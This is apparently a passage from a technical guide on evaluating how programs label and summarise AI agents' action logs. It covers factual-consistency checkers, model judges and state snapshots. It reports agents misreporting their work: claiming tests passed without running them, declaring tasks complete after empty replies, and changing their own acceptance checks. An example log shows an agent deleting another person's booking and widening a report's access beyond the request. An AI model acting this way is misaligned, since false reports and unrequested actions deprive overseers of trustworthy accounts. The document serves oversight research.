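The user's request makes the program more likely to label actions with their usual purpose, and so does an agent's written plan, especially if the program reuses the plan's headings as labels. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* assumes that every recorded run achieves its goal, which keeps the research task simple but excludes the cases where a label would mislead.

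Training data can contain the same assumption. About 59,000 of the 72,511 labeled segments in Act2Intention, the phone benchmark by Yan and colleagues, are synthetic. A language model wrote an intention, an agent tried to carry it out on an emulated phone, and the intention became the label for whatever the agent did. Another model checked the final screenshot and descriptions of the actions, and discarded 13% of the runs for not reaching their goal. A program trained on the remaining runs learns that an agent's actions match its instructions. The example log might well have passed this check, since its last screen shows a message to Dana containing the link.

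A program that reads the whole log first may also use later events to explain why earlier ones happened. The agent emailed Dana the link at events 14–16, so the program may conclude that the agent changed the access at event 12 for her. Later events are good evidence of what an event did. For example, Cohen and colleagues give their model the events just before and after each one, because the next screenshot often shows the result of a click. But later events are weaker evidence of why an event happened. An evaluator can test a label by cutting the log off at the end of the step. If the log stopped after event 13, "Shared the report with Dana" would be false, and the later email doesn't change what the agent did in the dialog.

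Finally, a program may copy the agent's own reason. If the agent had written "giving Dana access" at event 12, the program could use that phrase as a label, but an agent may describe what it planned instead of what it did. If the agent gives no reason, the program may have to invent one. The first stage of Yan and colleagues' program describes each action in at most 20 words, in a fixed form that ends with "to [Purpose]". The form has no option for an unclear purpose, and the stage that divides and labels the log receives only these descriptions, so a guess about one click can become evidence for the label of a whole step.

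To find the cause, an evaluator can rerun the program while withholding the request, the later events, or the agent's text, one at a time. If the label is still "Shared the report with Dana" whichever one is withheld, the program is probably relying on what usually happens in such dialogs. A second test uses two nearly identical logs. In one, the agent confirms Dana's address and leaves the access setting alone, and in the other it does what it did in the example. A program that gives both logs the same label isn't using the events that distinguish them.

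### Which purpose counts as the actual one

An evaluator needs a standard for the correct purpose before calling a label wrong. If the log records a person's actions, the evaluator can at least ask that person. Other people's guesses are a poor substitute. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the goals that different people wrote for the same run matched in only 80% of web runs and 76% of phone runs, and they suggest treating these rates as a practical ceiling for programs.

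When an agent performed the actions, the evaluator can judge a label by the user's request, the agent's stated reason, or the effect of the events. The same label can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. The table assumes that the agent wrote "giving Dana access" at event 12 and "finalizing the booking" at event 8.

| Events | Label | By the request | By the stated reason | By the effect |
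|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 | Shared the report with Dana | Correct | Correct | Wrong: she got no access |
| 10–13 | Opened the report to anyone with the link | Wrong: nobody asked for this | Wrong: the agent mentioned only Dana | Correct |
| 7–9 | Finished booking Room 4B | Correct | Correct | True, but omits the deletion |
| 7–9 | Replaced a colleague's booking | Wrong: nobody asked for this | Wrong: the agent mentioned only finishing | Correct |

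Labels can be checked against the user's request, which the agent can't alter. But labels that match the request mostly repeat what users already know, and they can't describe an action the user didn't ask for. In the table, the two labels that would alert the user to a problem fail this check.

The stated reason is the closest thing in the log to the agent's own purpose, and it can help explain a mistake. "Giving Dana access" would suggest that the agent misunderstood the dialog, while "making the report public" would suggest that it misunderstood the request. However, if labels are judged by whether they match the stated reason, a program that copies a false reason word for word would get a perfect score.

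If the computer recorded an event's effect, an evaluator can check it without relying on the agent's account. But the effect may not show the purpose. Event 8 deleted a colleague's booking, for example, probably because the agent wanted the room. Some events, such as the search at event 6, change nothing. Cohen and colleagues describe a task to delete all emails from a certain sender when there are none. The person looks, finds nothing and stops, so no one could tell from the log that the goal was to delete anything. The label "Deleted all emails from this sender" would match the request but be false. "Found no emails from this sender" would be true, though it wouldn't explain why the person was looking.

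In a summary that people use to oversee an agent, a label should count as wrong if it misstates the action's effect, because users have to deal with the effects. The summary can still include the request and the stated reason if it attributes them, as in "for your request to send Dana the report" or "the agent's reason: giving Dana access". Readers can check in the log that the user made the request and that the agent wrote the reason, even if nobody can confirm that the reason was the real one. For events with no lasting effect, the label should report the operation and what it returned. When people review their own work, for instance to remember what they were doing, their own statement is a better standard than the effect.

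### Phone users who stated their own purposes

Yan and colleagues used that last standard. Their labels were statements that phone users typed each time they switched apps, shortened before release into brief task descriptions. The recordings, from March and April 2024, gave 13,149 real segments of about ten actions each. People seem to have typed each statement as they entered an app, so a label would not reflect a change of mind a minute later.

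The researchers then fine-tuned small language models to divide a sequence of actions into segments and label each one. They scored each label by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the person's label. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a score of 1 means that the two labels have the same embedding. All the test data came from real users. Most of them also had earlier recordings in the training data, but ten did not.

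| Model | Segments with both ends correct | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 0.24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned, new people | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-7B, fine-tuned, new people | 88.6% | 0.37 |

Two fine-tuned models placed every boundary correctly, but their labels reached a similarity of only about 0.5. The boundaries were easier to find because they coincide with app switches and the models received reference descriptions of each action. When a vision-language model wrote the descriptions instead, the fine-tuned Qwen model got at best 92.9% of the segments right, with a label similarity of 0.45. The general-purpose models that scored low, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

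A similarity of 0.49 is hard to interpret alone, but another experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough baseline. They fine-tuned models to predict a person's next intention from the previous fifty intentions and the time, before the person had acted. The Qwen model scored 0.40 on this task, only 0.09 less than when it had all the person's actions. They didn't design the two tests to be compared, and a measure of shared wording rose further, from 32 to 50. Still, the small gap in similarity suggests that a labeling model can get much of its score from knowing what people usually do.

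To see what was wrong with the labels, the researchers took 100 random cases with correct boundaries and sorted the 25 with the lowest similarity into four types of error by hand. The examples below apply those types to events 10–13 of the example log, with "Opened the Q3 report to anyone with the link" as the reference.

| Type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Over-general | Worked on a document |
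| Missing detail | Changed the report's sharing settings |
| Rewording | Let anybody who has the link view the Q3 report |
| Wrong | Shared the report with Dana |

Over-general labels and missing details accounted for most of the low-scoring cases. Yan and colleagues conclude that the low similarity partly reflects a difference in detail, because short model labels were compared with more specific human ones. That is a fair reading of the 25 or so cases they sorted, but it doesn't show how often the models named the wrong purpose, since they didn't sort the other 75 and a wrong label can score well. "Shared the report with Dana" has much of its wording in common with the reference, so its embedding would probably be closer than that of "Worked on a document", which is vague but true. An evaluator looking for wrong purposes should therefore read labels from the whole range of scores. Missing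 details also matter more in some labels than others. "Changed the report's sharing settings" is true, but it leaves out who can now open the report.

### Commands that can explore or check

Commands that only read data are similarly ambiguous in coding agents' logs. An agent may use grep, which searches files for a piece of text, to find where a function is defined or to check that the function's old name no longer appears after a rename. The difference matters because readers who see "verified the change" may think they don't need to check it themselves.

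*AgentLens* assigns every action to exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). Its rules always count grep as exploration, even after an edit, because a search doesn't show that the edit is correct. Rereading a file that the agent has edited counts as verification. Giving every terminal command the same label put 70–80% of the actions into one category.

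In the validation test, five software engineers and two language models labeled 200 actions and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.933. The rules matched the consensus on 180 of the 192 actions that had one. According to *AgentLens*, the main disagreements were over file reads after an edit, which the annotators labeled verification and the rules labeled exploration. The paper describes the rules' label as a cautious choice that avoids giving agents too much credit for checking.

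The published scores for each category suggest the opposite, that the rules credit agents with more checking than the annotators did. The annotators labeled 55 actions as verification, and the rules missed only one of them. But the rules labeled 63 actions as verification, including nine that the annotators had put in other categories, mostly exploration. A reread after an edit is usually a check, but the rules apparently also counted some rereads that weren't.

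Usual behavior also differs between agents. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, on the same 300 tasks, Claude Code reread code directly before or after an edit 56 times, while Mini-SWE-Agent did so 274 to 374 times, depending on its language model. Mini-SWE-Agent edits through shell commands that can fail without any message, so it rereads the code to find the right place or to see whether the edit worked. Claude Code's editing tool shows the updated code automatically. Mini-SWE-Agent also often runs grep on code it has just displayed, only to get the line numbers. Rules based on one agent's habits could therefore assign the wrong purpose to another agent's actions.

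The annotators' agreement doesn't show what a command was for, either, because people who share an expectation about rereads will agree even when it is wrong in a particular case.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is for labels to give the operation and its object instead of the motive. "Set the Q3 report's access to anyone with the link" can be written without guessing about Dana. "Searched for the old function name and found no matches" lets a reader decide whether that check was enough. Verbs that imply a result, such as "shared", "fixed", "verified" and "cleaned up", need particular care. The drawback is that readers have to work out how each step serves the request, and the labels get longer. Events 1–4 would become "Opened the calendar, went to Thursday, clicked 15:00 and chose Room 4B", which is almost as detailed as the log. A program could use plain operations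 for steps that change something and allow purposes such as "Looked for a room" elsewhere.

An instruction to be brief isn't enough to get a model to write such labels. Cohen and colleagues found that their model left out crucial details when asked for concise summaries of single actions, and speculated too much when asked for everything, including the intent. They then gave the model separate fields for the relevant details on the screen and for what the user did. It still sometimes added its own interpretation, so they created a third field called "speculative intent" and deleted its contents before the next stage.

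Fine-tuning can bring the speculation back. Cohen and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model added details that weren't in its input, and they traced this to the training examples. The target was the user's complete goal, but the input was a summary that might lack part of it, so the model learned to fill gaps sometimes. They used a language model to remove from the targets every detail that the input didn't support. This loses some useful information. If the log doesn't show that the user wanted a cheap flight, the label will leave that out, even when a guess would have been right.

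A program should also be able to leave the purpose open. *PersonalAlign* (2026), a study of phone agents that adapt to a user's past behaviour, lets its human annotators mark a case as uncertain, and a program has no better access to people's motives than they do. But a cautious program may leave many cases blank. Yan and colleagues measured this for predictions of what users would do next. A second model rated its confidence in each prediction, and the program showed only those rated above a threshold.

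| Confidence threshold | Predictions shown | Shown predictions that an agent then carried out successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.7% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 29.4% |
| 0.80 | 14% | 34.6% |

When six out of seven predictions were withheld, about two thirds of the rest were still unsuccessful, partly because the agent failed at more than half of the tasks even when it had the correct intention. Labeling past events should be easier than predicting future ones, so the trade-off may be milder for labels. It is milder still if only the purpose is marked "unknown", because "Opened the report to anyone with the link, purpose unclear" still gives the user the important fact. Evaluators should report how often a program leaves the purpose open, because a program that always does so would never name a wrong one.

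When the current context leaves a user's intent unclear, *IntPro* (2026) searches that user's earlier interactions for similar cases. This probably helps an assistant that serves someone with regular habits. In a summary for checking an agent, though, the label would still name a usual purpose, only this user's instead of most people's. If the user has always shared reports with Dana by name, that history makes the false label more likely.

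When a purpose is useful, the display can show it separately from the operation. The step could have "Opened the Q3 report to anyone with the link" as its main line and "probably to send Dana the report" below it in smaller type. Doing this for every step doubles the number of lines, and readers may overlook the "probably". Wrong guesses also matter more if another agent relies on them. Yang and colleagues found that information about users' states and intentions improved models' predictions of what help users needed by up to 50.2 percentage points. A wrong intention could presumably mislead a model about as strongly, so a program that passes its summary to another agent should mark its guesses or leave them out.

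It can also help to have a program label the steps before it sees the request or the agent's text. A second pass can then compare the labels with the request and add purposes where they fit. If the user wanted to send a report to one person and the first pass labeled a step "Opened the report to anyone with the link", the second pass could flag the mismatch. The second pass requires another model call, and its instructions must forbid rewriting the first labels.

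## Scoring labels with factual-consistency methods from text summarization

An evaluator can check one label by reading the events behind it, but checking the labels for thousands of logs requires an automatic score. Text summarization researchers have a similar problem, because a program that summarizes a news article may add things the article doesn't support. They call a summary factually consistent if the source supports everything in it. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) point out in *SummaC* that a summary that adds a correct fact from elsewhere is accurate but inconsistent. For a label, the source is the log, so a consistency score shows whether the log supports the label, but not whether the log is right.

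### Comparing a summary with its source

Many of these methods use entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained such a model, FactCC, on sentences from news articles that they altered by rule, so they didn't have to label examples by hand. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a paraphrase that the article still supported. Swapping a name or number, or adding "not", gave a false sentence. Trained on about a million such examples, FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Models trained on existing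 entailment data scored about 52%. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which are hard to produce by rule.

Laban and colleagues attributed the poor results of ordinary entailment models to length, because researchers had trained these models on pairs of single sentences and then given them whole articles. The simpler version of SummaC compares every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. In their example, the three summary sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67, and the low third score shows which sentence is unsupported. Given the whole article and summary at once, the same model scored the summary 0.91. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as following the same procedure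 but dividing the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, which generates 20 questions from a summary. A model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the two answers. For the label "Shared the report with Dana", one question might be "Who received access to the report?" The model would answer "Dana" from the label but should answer "anyone with the link" from the log.

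QAGS scores correlated with human judgements at 0.55 for summaries that kept close to the article's wording, but at only 0.17 for more heavily reworded ones. Labels are more like the reworded summaries, since they share few words with the clicks they describe. QAGS also generates its questions from the summary, so it can't detect what the summary leaves out. To avoid this, some methods generate questions from the source. An evaluator could likewise generate questions from the actions that annotators flagged as consequential. For event 8 of the example log, the question "What happened to the existing booking?" has no answer in the label "Booked Room 4B".

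A third approach splits a text into claims, each a single checkable statement. *FActScore* (2023) defines its score as the fraction of a text's claims that the source supports. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model to check whole sentences and compared it with earlier checkers on ten datasets.

| Checker | Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck, best version | Trained entailment model | 74.7% |
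| AlignScore | Entailment on chunks | 70.4% |
| SummaC, averaging version | Entailment on sentence pairs | 67.9% |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 66.5% |
| SummaC, trained version | Entailment on sentence pairs | 62.1% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because every model in the table dates from 2024 or earlier. They also show that scores transfer poorly from one benchmark to another. The trained version of SummaC had reached 74.4% on Laban and colleagues' own benchmark, twelve points higher than in the table. The two benchmarks contained different texts, and *MiniCheck* used one fixed cutoff for all datasets, whereas earlier researchers had usually tuned a cutoff for each. A borrowed checker's score will probably drop again on action logs. In the 2026 study of coding agents described below, a small language model from October 2025 reached 61% on claims about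 agents' work.

Splitting sentences into claims before checking them did not consistently help in the *MiniCheck* experiments. GPT-4's score rose 0.3 points, the score of MiniCheck's best version fell 1.4, and checking cost two to four times as much. But splitting shows which part of a label is wrong, which helps whoever has to fix the program that wrote it.

### One label under a strict and a lenient judge

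The label "Shared the report with Dana" can be split into three claims, and a language model can judge each one against the logged events. A lenient judge accepts a claim if the events make it likely, while a strict judge accepts it only if the events show it, so missing evidence counts as a failure.

| Claim | Evidence in the example log | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object was the Q3 report | Events 6 and 10 | Supported | Supported |
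| The agent gave someone access to it | Event 12 | Supported | Supported |
| That someone was Dana | Event 11: address typed but never confirmed | Supported | Unsupported |

The lenient verdict has some basis, since Dana's address is in the log, the user asked the agent to send her the report, and she received a working link three events later. Under that verdict, the label scores 3/3. The strict verdict gives 2/3, or 0.67, which still suggests that the label is mostly right, although the false claim is the one the user would rely on. It is safer to fail a label if any of its claims fails, which is the rule *MiniCheck* used when it tested splitting.

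That rule also makes the result depend less on how the judge splits the label. Another judge might add a fourth claim, implied by the label, that nobody except Dana gained access. Event 12 contradicts it, so the strict score falls to 2/4. A judge that didn't split the label would score it 0/1. The label fails in all three cases.

Strictness also depends on the wording of the instructions. Yan and colleagues told the model that checked their synthetic phone runs to reject a run if a critical step was missing or the final state was uncertain, and to treat bare screen coordinates as weak evidence. But under the same instructions, runs "likely achieved but not fully evidenced" score 60 to 89, so the strict rule holds only if the passing score is 90. Evaluators who adapt such a prompt should ask for a verdict on each claim instead of a score out of 100.

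### What changes when the source is a log

Entailment models take sentences as input, so a program first has to turn each logged event into a sentence, which it can't do if the log records only coordinates. The sentence should leave out any guess at why the user took the action, or that guess will be scored as support for the label.

A log also describes a changing situation, so one event can undo another. If an agent adds a lamp to a shopping cart and later removes it, the first event still fully supports "Added a lamp to the cart". SummaC and AlignScore keep the best match for each sentence, so the removal would not lower the score. In the example log, event 11 would probably be the best match for "Shared the report with Dana". The evidence against that label is that the agent never confirmed the address, and comparing pairs can't detect a missing event. The checker therefore needs to read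 the whole step at once, with any later events that affect the same object. Fixed chunks are a poor substitute because they could separate the typed address from the change of access.

Even a correct claim can depend on several events. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) had two researchers mark every event needed to verify the answers from 96 web-agent runs. The runs averaged 12.26 events, of which 3.09 were evidence, and the researchers agreed well (kappa 0.803). Verifying an answer about the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, for example, requires the location searched, the student filter, the sorting order and the result. A checker that looks for only one matching event would find the results page and accept the answer even if the agent had never applied the filter.

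Zhang and colleagues also built a system in which a language model selects the evidence pages. It found 86.3% of the pages the researchers had marked, and 80.2% of the pages it selected were correct. This is useful to a person who can also look at other pages, but a checker that sees only the selected pages would miss about one in seven of the marked ones.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind FActScore: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. All three can fail for action logs. People can reasonably argue over whether Dana's typed address counts as sharing, deleting something matters more than choosing a time slot, and later events can reverse earlier ones.

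Claims about outcomes should be checked differently from claims about actions. One event can support an action claim such as "Set the report's access to anyone with the link", but an outcome claim such as "All tests pass" needs an event that checked the outcome and the result of that check. In one session from the 2026 study, the agent reported that all tests passed after searching the test files without running them. The judge should have to name the event that verified each outcome claim. By this standard, "Booked Room 4B" is unverified, because the last calendar event in the example log is a save and the log contains no confirmation.

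*MiniCheck* puts contradicted claims and claims without evidence into one "unsupported" class because contradictions were rare in its data. The two are worth separating when checking labels, because a reader who learns that a test failed has to fix something, while a reader who learns that nobody ran the tests only has to run them.

### Scoring claims in both directions

FActScore measures only precision, so a program can raise its score by writing less. "Worked on a document" would get a perfect score as a label for events 10–13. *Bi-Fact* (Caduri, Efros and colleagues, 2025) adds recall for a closely related task, inferring what a person was trying to do from their clicks. A language model splits the human-written intent into claims once, and the same claims are used for every program. It then splits the program's version similarly and checks each version's claims against the full text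 of the other. If a person wrote "book a business-class flight to Paris" and a program wrote "book a flight to Paris", every claim in the program's version is right, but the business-class claim is missing.

Bi-Fact compares two texts and doesn't use the log. For labels, it seems better to measure precision against the log, since a human reference label can also be wrong, and recall against the human label, since a summary shouldn't include every event. For example, the human label for events 10–13 might be "Opened the Q3 report to anyone with the link", which contains three claims: the object was the Q3 report, the agent changed who can open it, and anyone with the link now can.

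| Label | Precision, strict judge | Precision, lenient judge | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on a document | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/3 |
| Changed the report's sharing settings | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Shared the report with Dana | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Opened the Q3 report to anyone with the link | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Under the lenient judge, the false label about Dana scores as well as the vague but true label about sharing settings. Recall doesn't distinguish them either, so whether their scores differ depends on the choice of judge.

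Caduri and colleagues tested Bi-Fact on 400 pairs of intents that people had already judged as describing the same task or not, keeping a tenth of the pairs for tuning. Bi-Fact's agreement with the human judgments had a kappa of 0.508, compared with 0.467 for an entailment model applied to whole intents. But about a third of the pairs that Bi-Fact accepted were not matches, compared with 10% for the entailment model, which found fewer than half of the true matches. The entailment model's errors may be preferable for checking an agent's work, because a wrongly rejected label needs a second look, while a wrongly accepted one is shown to a user.

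Caduri and colleagues also tested embedding similarity, the kind of score Yan and colleagues used for their labels, and reported a kappa of only 0.316 for it. But the precision of 0.963 and recall of 0.513 printed beside that kappa imply a value of about 0.54 on these data, which is higher than Bi-Fact's. One of these figures must be wrong, so it is unclear which method did best on this test. Bi-Fact has stronger support from a smaller test on 36 pairs that people had compared claim by claim. Its correlation with their scores was 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the next best method.

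Because a language model does the splitting and checking, the score varies when the same output is scored again. Cohen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.016. In one of their experiments, leaving out a data-cleaning stage lowered F1 from 0.752 to 0.738, a drop smaller than that standard deviation. Evaluators should therefore score each program several times before ranking two with similar scores.

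Counting claims after each stage of a program can also show where it loses information. Cohen and colleagues' program describes each event, then combines the descriptions into an intent. The first stage lost 16% of the facts in the human-written intents, and the second lost 18% of the rest. If a label omits a deletion, the same method would show whether the program missed it when describing the event or dropped it when writing the label.

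### How much coding agents' reports leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) applied claim checking to logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its actions and its final message to the user. Like grouped summaries, these final messages have to fit a long log into a few lines.

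A language model extracted 20,641 claims from the messages. About 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes, and 5% about things the agent had not done. If a claim named a file or command, a rule matched it to the first log entry containing that name. Other claims went to a model judge, which saw candidate actions from the log. Each claim could match at most one action, and omission was

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches) / (all logged actions)

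Over 5,115 sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. With one match per claim, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, so omission is at least 0.93. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that much of the figure comes from scale. A claim such as "Updated all the import statements" might cover thirty edits but counts as one match, so the figure should not be read as the share of the work that agents conceal.

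Under this formula, a grouped summary would score better mostly by having more labels. The automatic grouping of the example log has three labels for sixteen events, so its omission can't be lower than 13/16, or 0.81. A grouping with a label for every event could reach 0. Applying the formula only to the flagged actions, and letting a label match every event it describes, is more useful. The automatic summary then omits both flagged actions, the deletion at event 8 and the change of access at event 12, so its omission is 1.

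Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, without adding any that merely seemed plausible. They sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and compared the counts with those in the log. The mean F1 was 0.202. They interpret this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but the score also depends heavily on length. A model that correctly listed four actions out of 59 would have an F1 of only 0.13. No human readers took part, so the result doesn't show what a developer would have understood.

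The omission rate in reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is little use as a warning that something went wrong.

### Reports that follow the plan

The study also compared the order of action types in the plan, log and report, using the longest common subsequence (LCS). LCS is the length of the longest sequence of types that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

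Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (length of plan)

Repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (length of report)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three. The divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, and the repair index is (3 − 2)/3, also 0.33. A positive repair index means the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

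In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, the mean divergence was 0.357, and agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. The median repair index was 0, so reports did not usually resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), so reports tended to be closer to the plan, relative to the log, when agents departed further from it.

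Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the repair index can't be above 0. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but controlling for length doesn't remove this limit. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the trend appears by chance.

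The finding is still plausible enough to affect how evaluators test labels. If a program reads the agent's plan or the agent's own account, evaluators should include extra logs in which the agent changed course and report their scores separately, because the many uneventful runs would hide the errors in an overall average.

### A model judge that accepted too much

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked their judge by hand before relying on it. They drew 99 claims that the matching rules could not place, and someone who had not seen the judge's verdicts decided whether an action in the log supported each one.

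| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, with a very low kappa of 0.185. Most of the judge's errors were claims it accepted and the human rejected (37, compared with 7 that it rejected and the human accepted). The human agreed with 44% of the judge's acceptances and 79% of its rejections. The judge's balanced accuracy was 61%.

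The judge would probably have done better on the full set of claims, because this sample held only the difficult ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report no second human coder, so some of the disagreement may be due to the first coder. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same family of models as most of the agents. Judges can favour text from their own family, but a planned comparison with another model wasn't done, so nobody knows whether that explains the disagreement here.

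The researchers published the failure and drew no conclusions from the judge's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims. They kept the omission figure because a lenient judge matches too many actions, so the true figure could only be higher.

A lenient judge is a bigger problem when its scores are used to compare programs, because leniency mostly raises the scores of programs whose labels overstate what happened. It raises the score of "Shared the report with Dana" but not of "Opened the Q3 report to anyone with the link", which was already correct. An evaluator could therefore choose the worse program.

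The scores are also hard to correct afterwards. This judge accepted 81% of true claims and 59% of false ones, so the estimated share of true claims is (accepted share − 0.59) / (0.81 − 0.59). Dividing by 0.22 turns an error of 5 percentage points in the accepted share into an error of about 23 points in the estimate.

### Validating a judge first

Validation starts with human verdicts, which also need checking. In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators judging news summaries reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure read much like kappa) of only 0.51 on one dataset and 0.34 on the other. Kryściński and colleagues abandoned crowdsourced labels because agreement was too low. As with boundaries, at least two people should therefore judge the same labels independently. If they can't agree, the codebook needs a clearer rule on what counts as support.

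Each verdict should be either pass or fail. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich initially allowed "partial" as an answer, 77% of judgements were "partial" and kappa was 0.106. Splitting a label into claims first makes it easier to choose, because a half-right label becomes one claim that passes and one that fails.

An evaluator should also set the pass mark before seeing the results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for the model that extracted the plans, requiring an F1 of 0.75. The model reached 0.814 on 50 passages, but that figure is slightly inflated because its precision counts individual plan steps (138 of 171 were in the text), while its recall counts passages in which the model missed nothing (41 of 50). For a judge of labels, the most important pass mark is a limit on the share of false labels it accepts. To be fairly confident that this share is below 5%, the evaluator needs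 to test the judge on about 60 false labels, and the judge has to reject all of them.

Real logs may not supply that many false labels, but an evaluator can make some by adapting FactCC's rules to logs. For example, the rules could swap the recipient's name, change "typed the address" to "confirmed the address", or replace "searched the test files" with "ran the tests". A judge that accepts these labels is unusable, but one that rejects them may still miss other errors. FactCC itself did worst on errors that no rule had produced, so the sample also needs false labels written by the programs under test.

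Asking the judge to cite the events behind each verdict makes the verdicts easier to check. When FactCC highlighted the relevant passages, annotators worked 21% faster, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25. Agreement was still poor, and some of the gain may have come from annotators looking at the same passage, whether or not it was the right one. So the human coders should not see the citations during validation.

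Once a judge passes the test, the evaluator should keep the model version and prompt fixed, and repeat the test if either changes. A judge that fails may still be useful for sorting labels. With error rates like those in the table, about four in five of the labels it rejects would be wrong, so a person could read all of those. They would also have to read a large random sample of the labels it accepts.

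## Checking labels against recorded changes in the computer's state

The example log contains no confirmation of the booking, so it can't show whether its first label is true. Most action logs have this weakness because they record attempts rather than results. A click may land on a disabled button, or a form may reject what the agent typed. Text-based checkers have the same limitation because they compare labels with the log. A stronger check compares labels with state changes, which are recorded differences in files, settings, accounts or messages before and after an event.

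Software can also ignore a command without reporting an error. *Experience Rot* (2026), a study of agents whose tools change between versions, uses a calendar, a task list and a mail client that do this. When an agent writes a value that the current version doesn't recognize, the stored record doesn't change. The agent can find this out only by running a separate command that shows the record in plain terms. A success message is also weak evidence of what a write changed. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) has a model review each write an agent makes, and warns the model that a tool may return only "success", omit fields it stored or hide changes to other fields.

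Agents' reports often claim more than what happened. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a run in which an agent tried to add files to a collection in the storage service Box, received empty replies, and declared the task complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). In one case, an agent edited code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the new code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. Comparing the files would have confirmed the edit, but only a list of the database's tables would have shown that the claim was false. The record used to check a label therefore has to cover the state that the label describes.

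A text-based checker can work well when the log contains the evidence. Yang and colleagues' checker, FaithDetector, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) of 93%. But in a separate set of 395 claims that users had challenged, the researchers left 56 unresolved because the records didn't show the state of the work.

### Taking and comparing snapshots

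The evaluator should record the state of everything the agent has permission to change, not only what the request mentions. For the example log, that means the room calendar with other people's bookings, the report and its access settings, and the user's mailbox. A recorder that copied only the user's own calendar would show the new booking but not the deleted one.

Software outside the agent's control should then take a snapshot, a copy of this state, before the first event and after each step. The agent's own checks are a poor substitute. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed tasks, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified every requirement. The agents had to invent their own acceptance tests, and one agent got a perfect result by changing what it compared.

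Comparing two snapshots gives lists of created, deleted and changed objects. A created object's identifier appears only in the later snapshot, a deleted object's identifier appears only in the earlier one, and a changed object appears in both with different contents. The check should match identifiers before comparing contents. The formulas in *Agent-Diff* subtract one table from the other, so, read literally, they would count an edited record as created, deleted and changed at once.

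Some fields, such as the time of the last update, change whenever anything else does. Pysklo and colleagues allow a list of fields to ignore for each task. Evaluators should write this list before seeing any results, because afterward they may be tempted to add any field whose changes don't match the labels.

The evaluator then has to link each change to an event. If the service stores the time of a change, the evaluator can match it with the times in the log. Otherwise the recorder has to take a snapshot after every event, which also catches changes that cancel out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a second write restores the original value, the first and last states are the same. If the agent had opened the report to everyone and closed it again later, comparing those two states would show no change, although strangers could have read the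 report in between.

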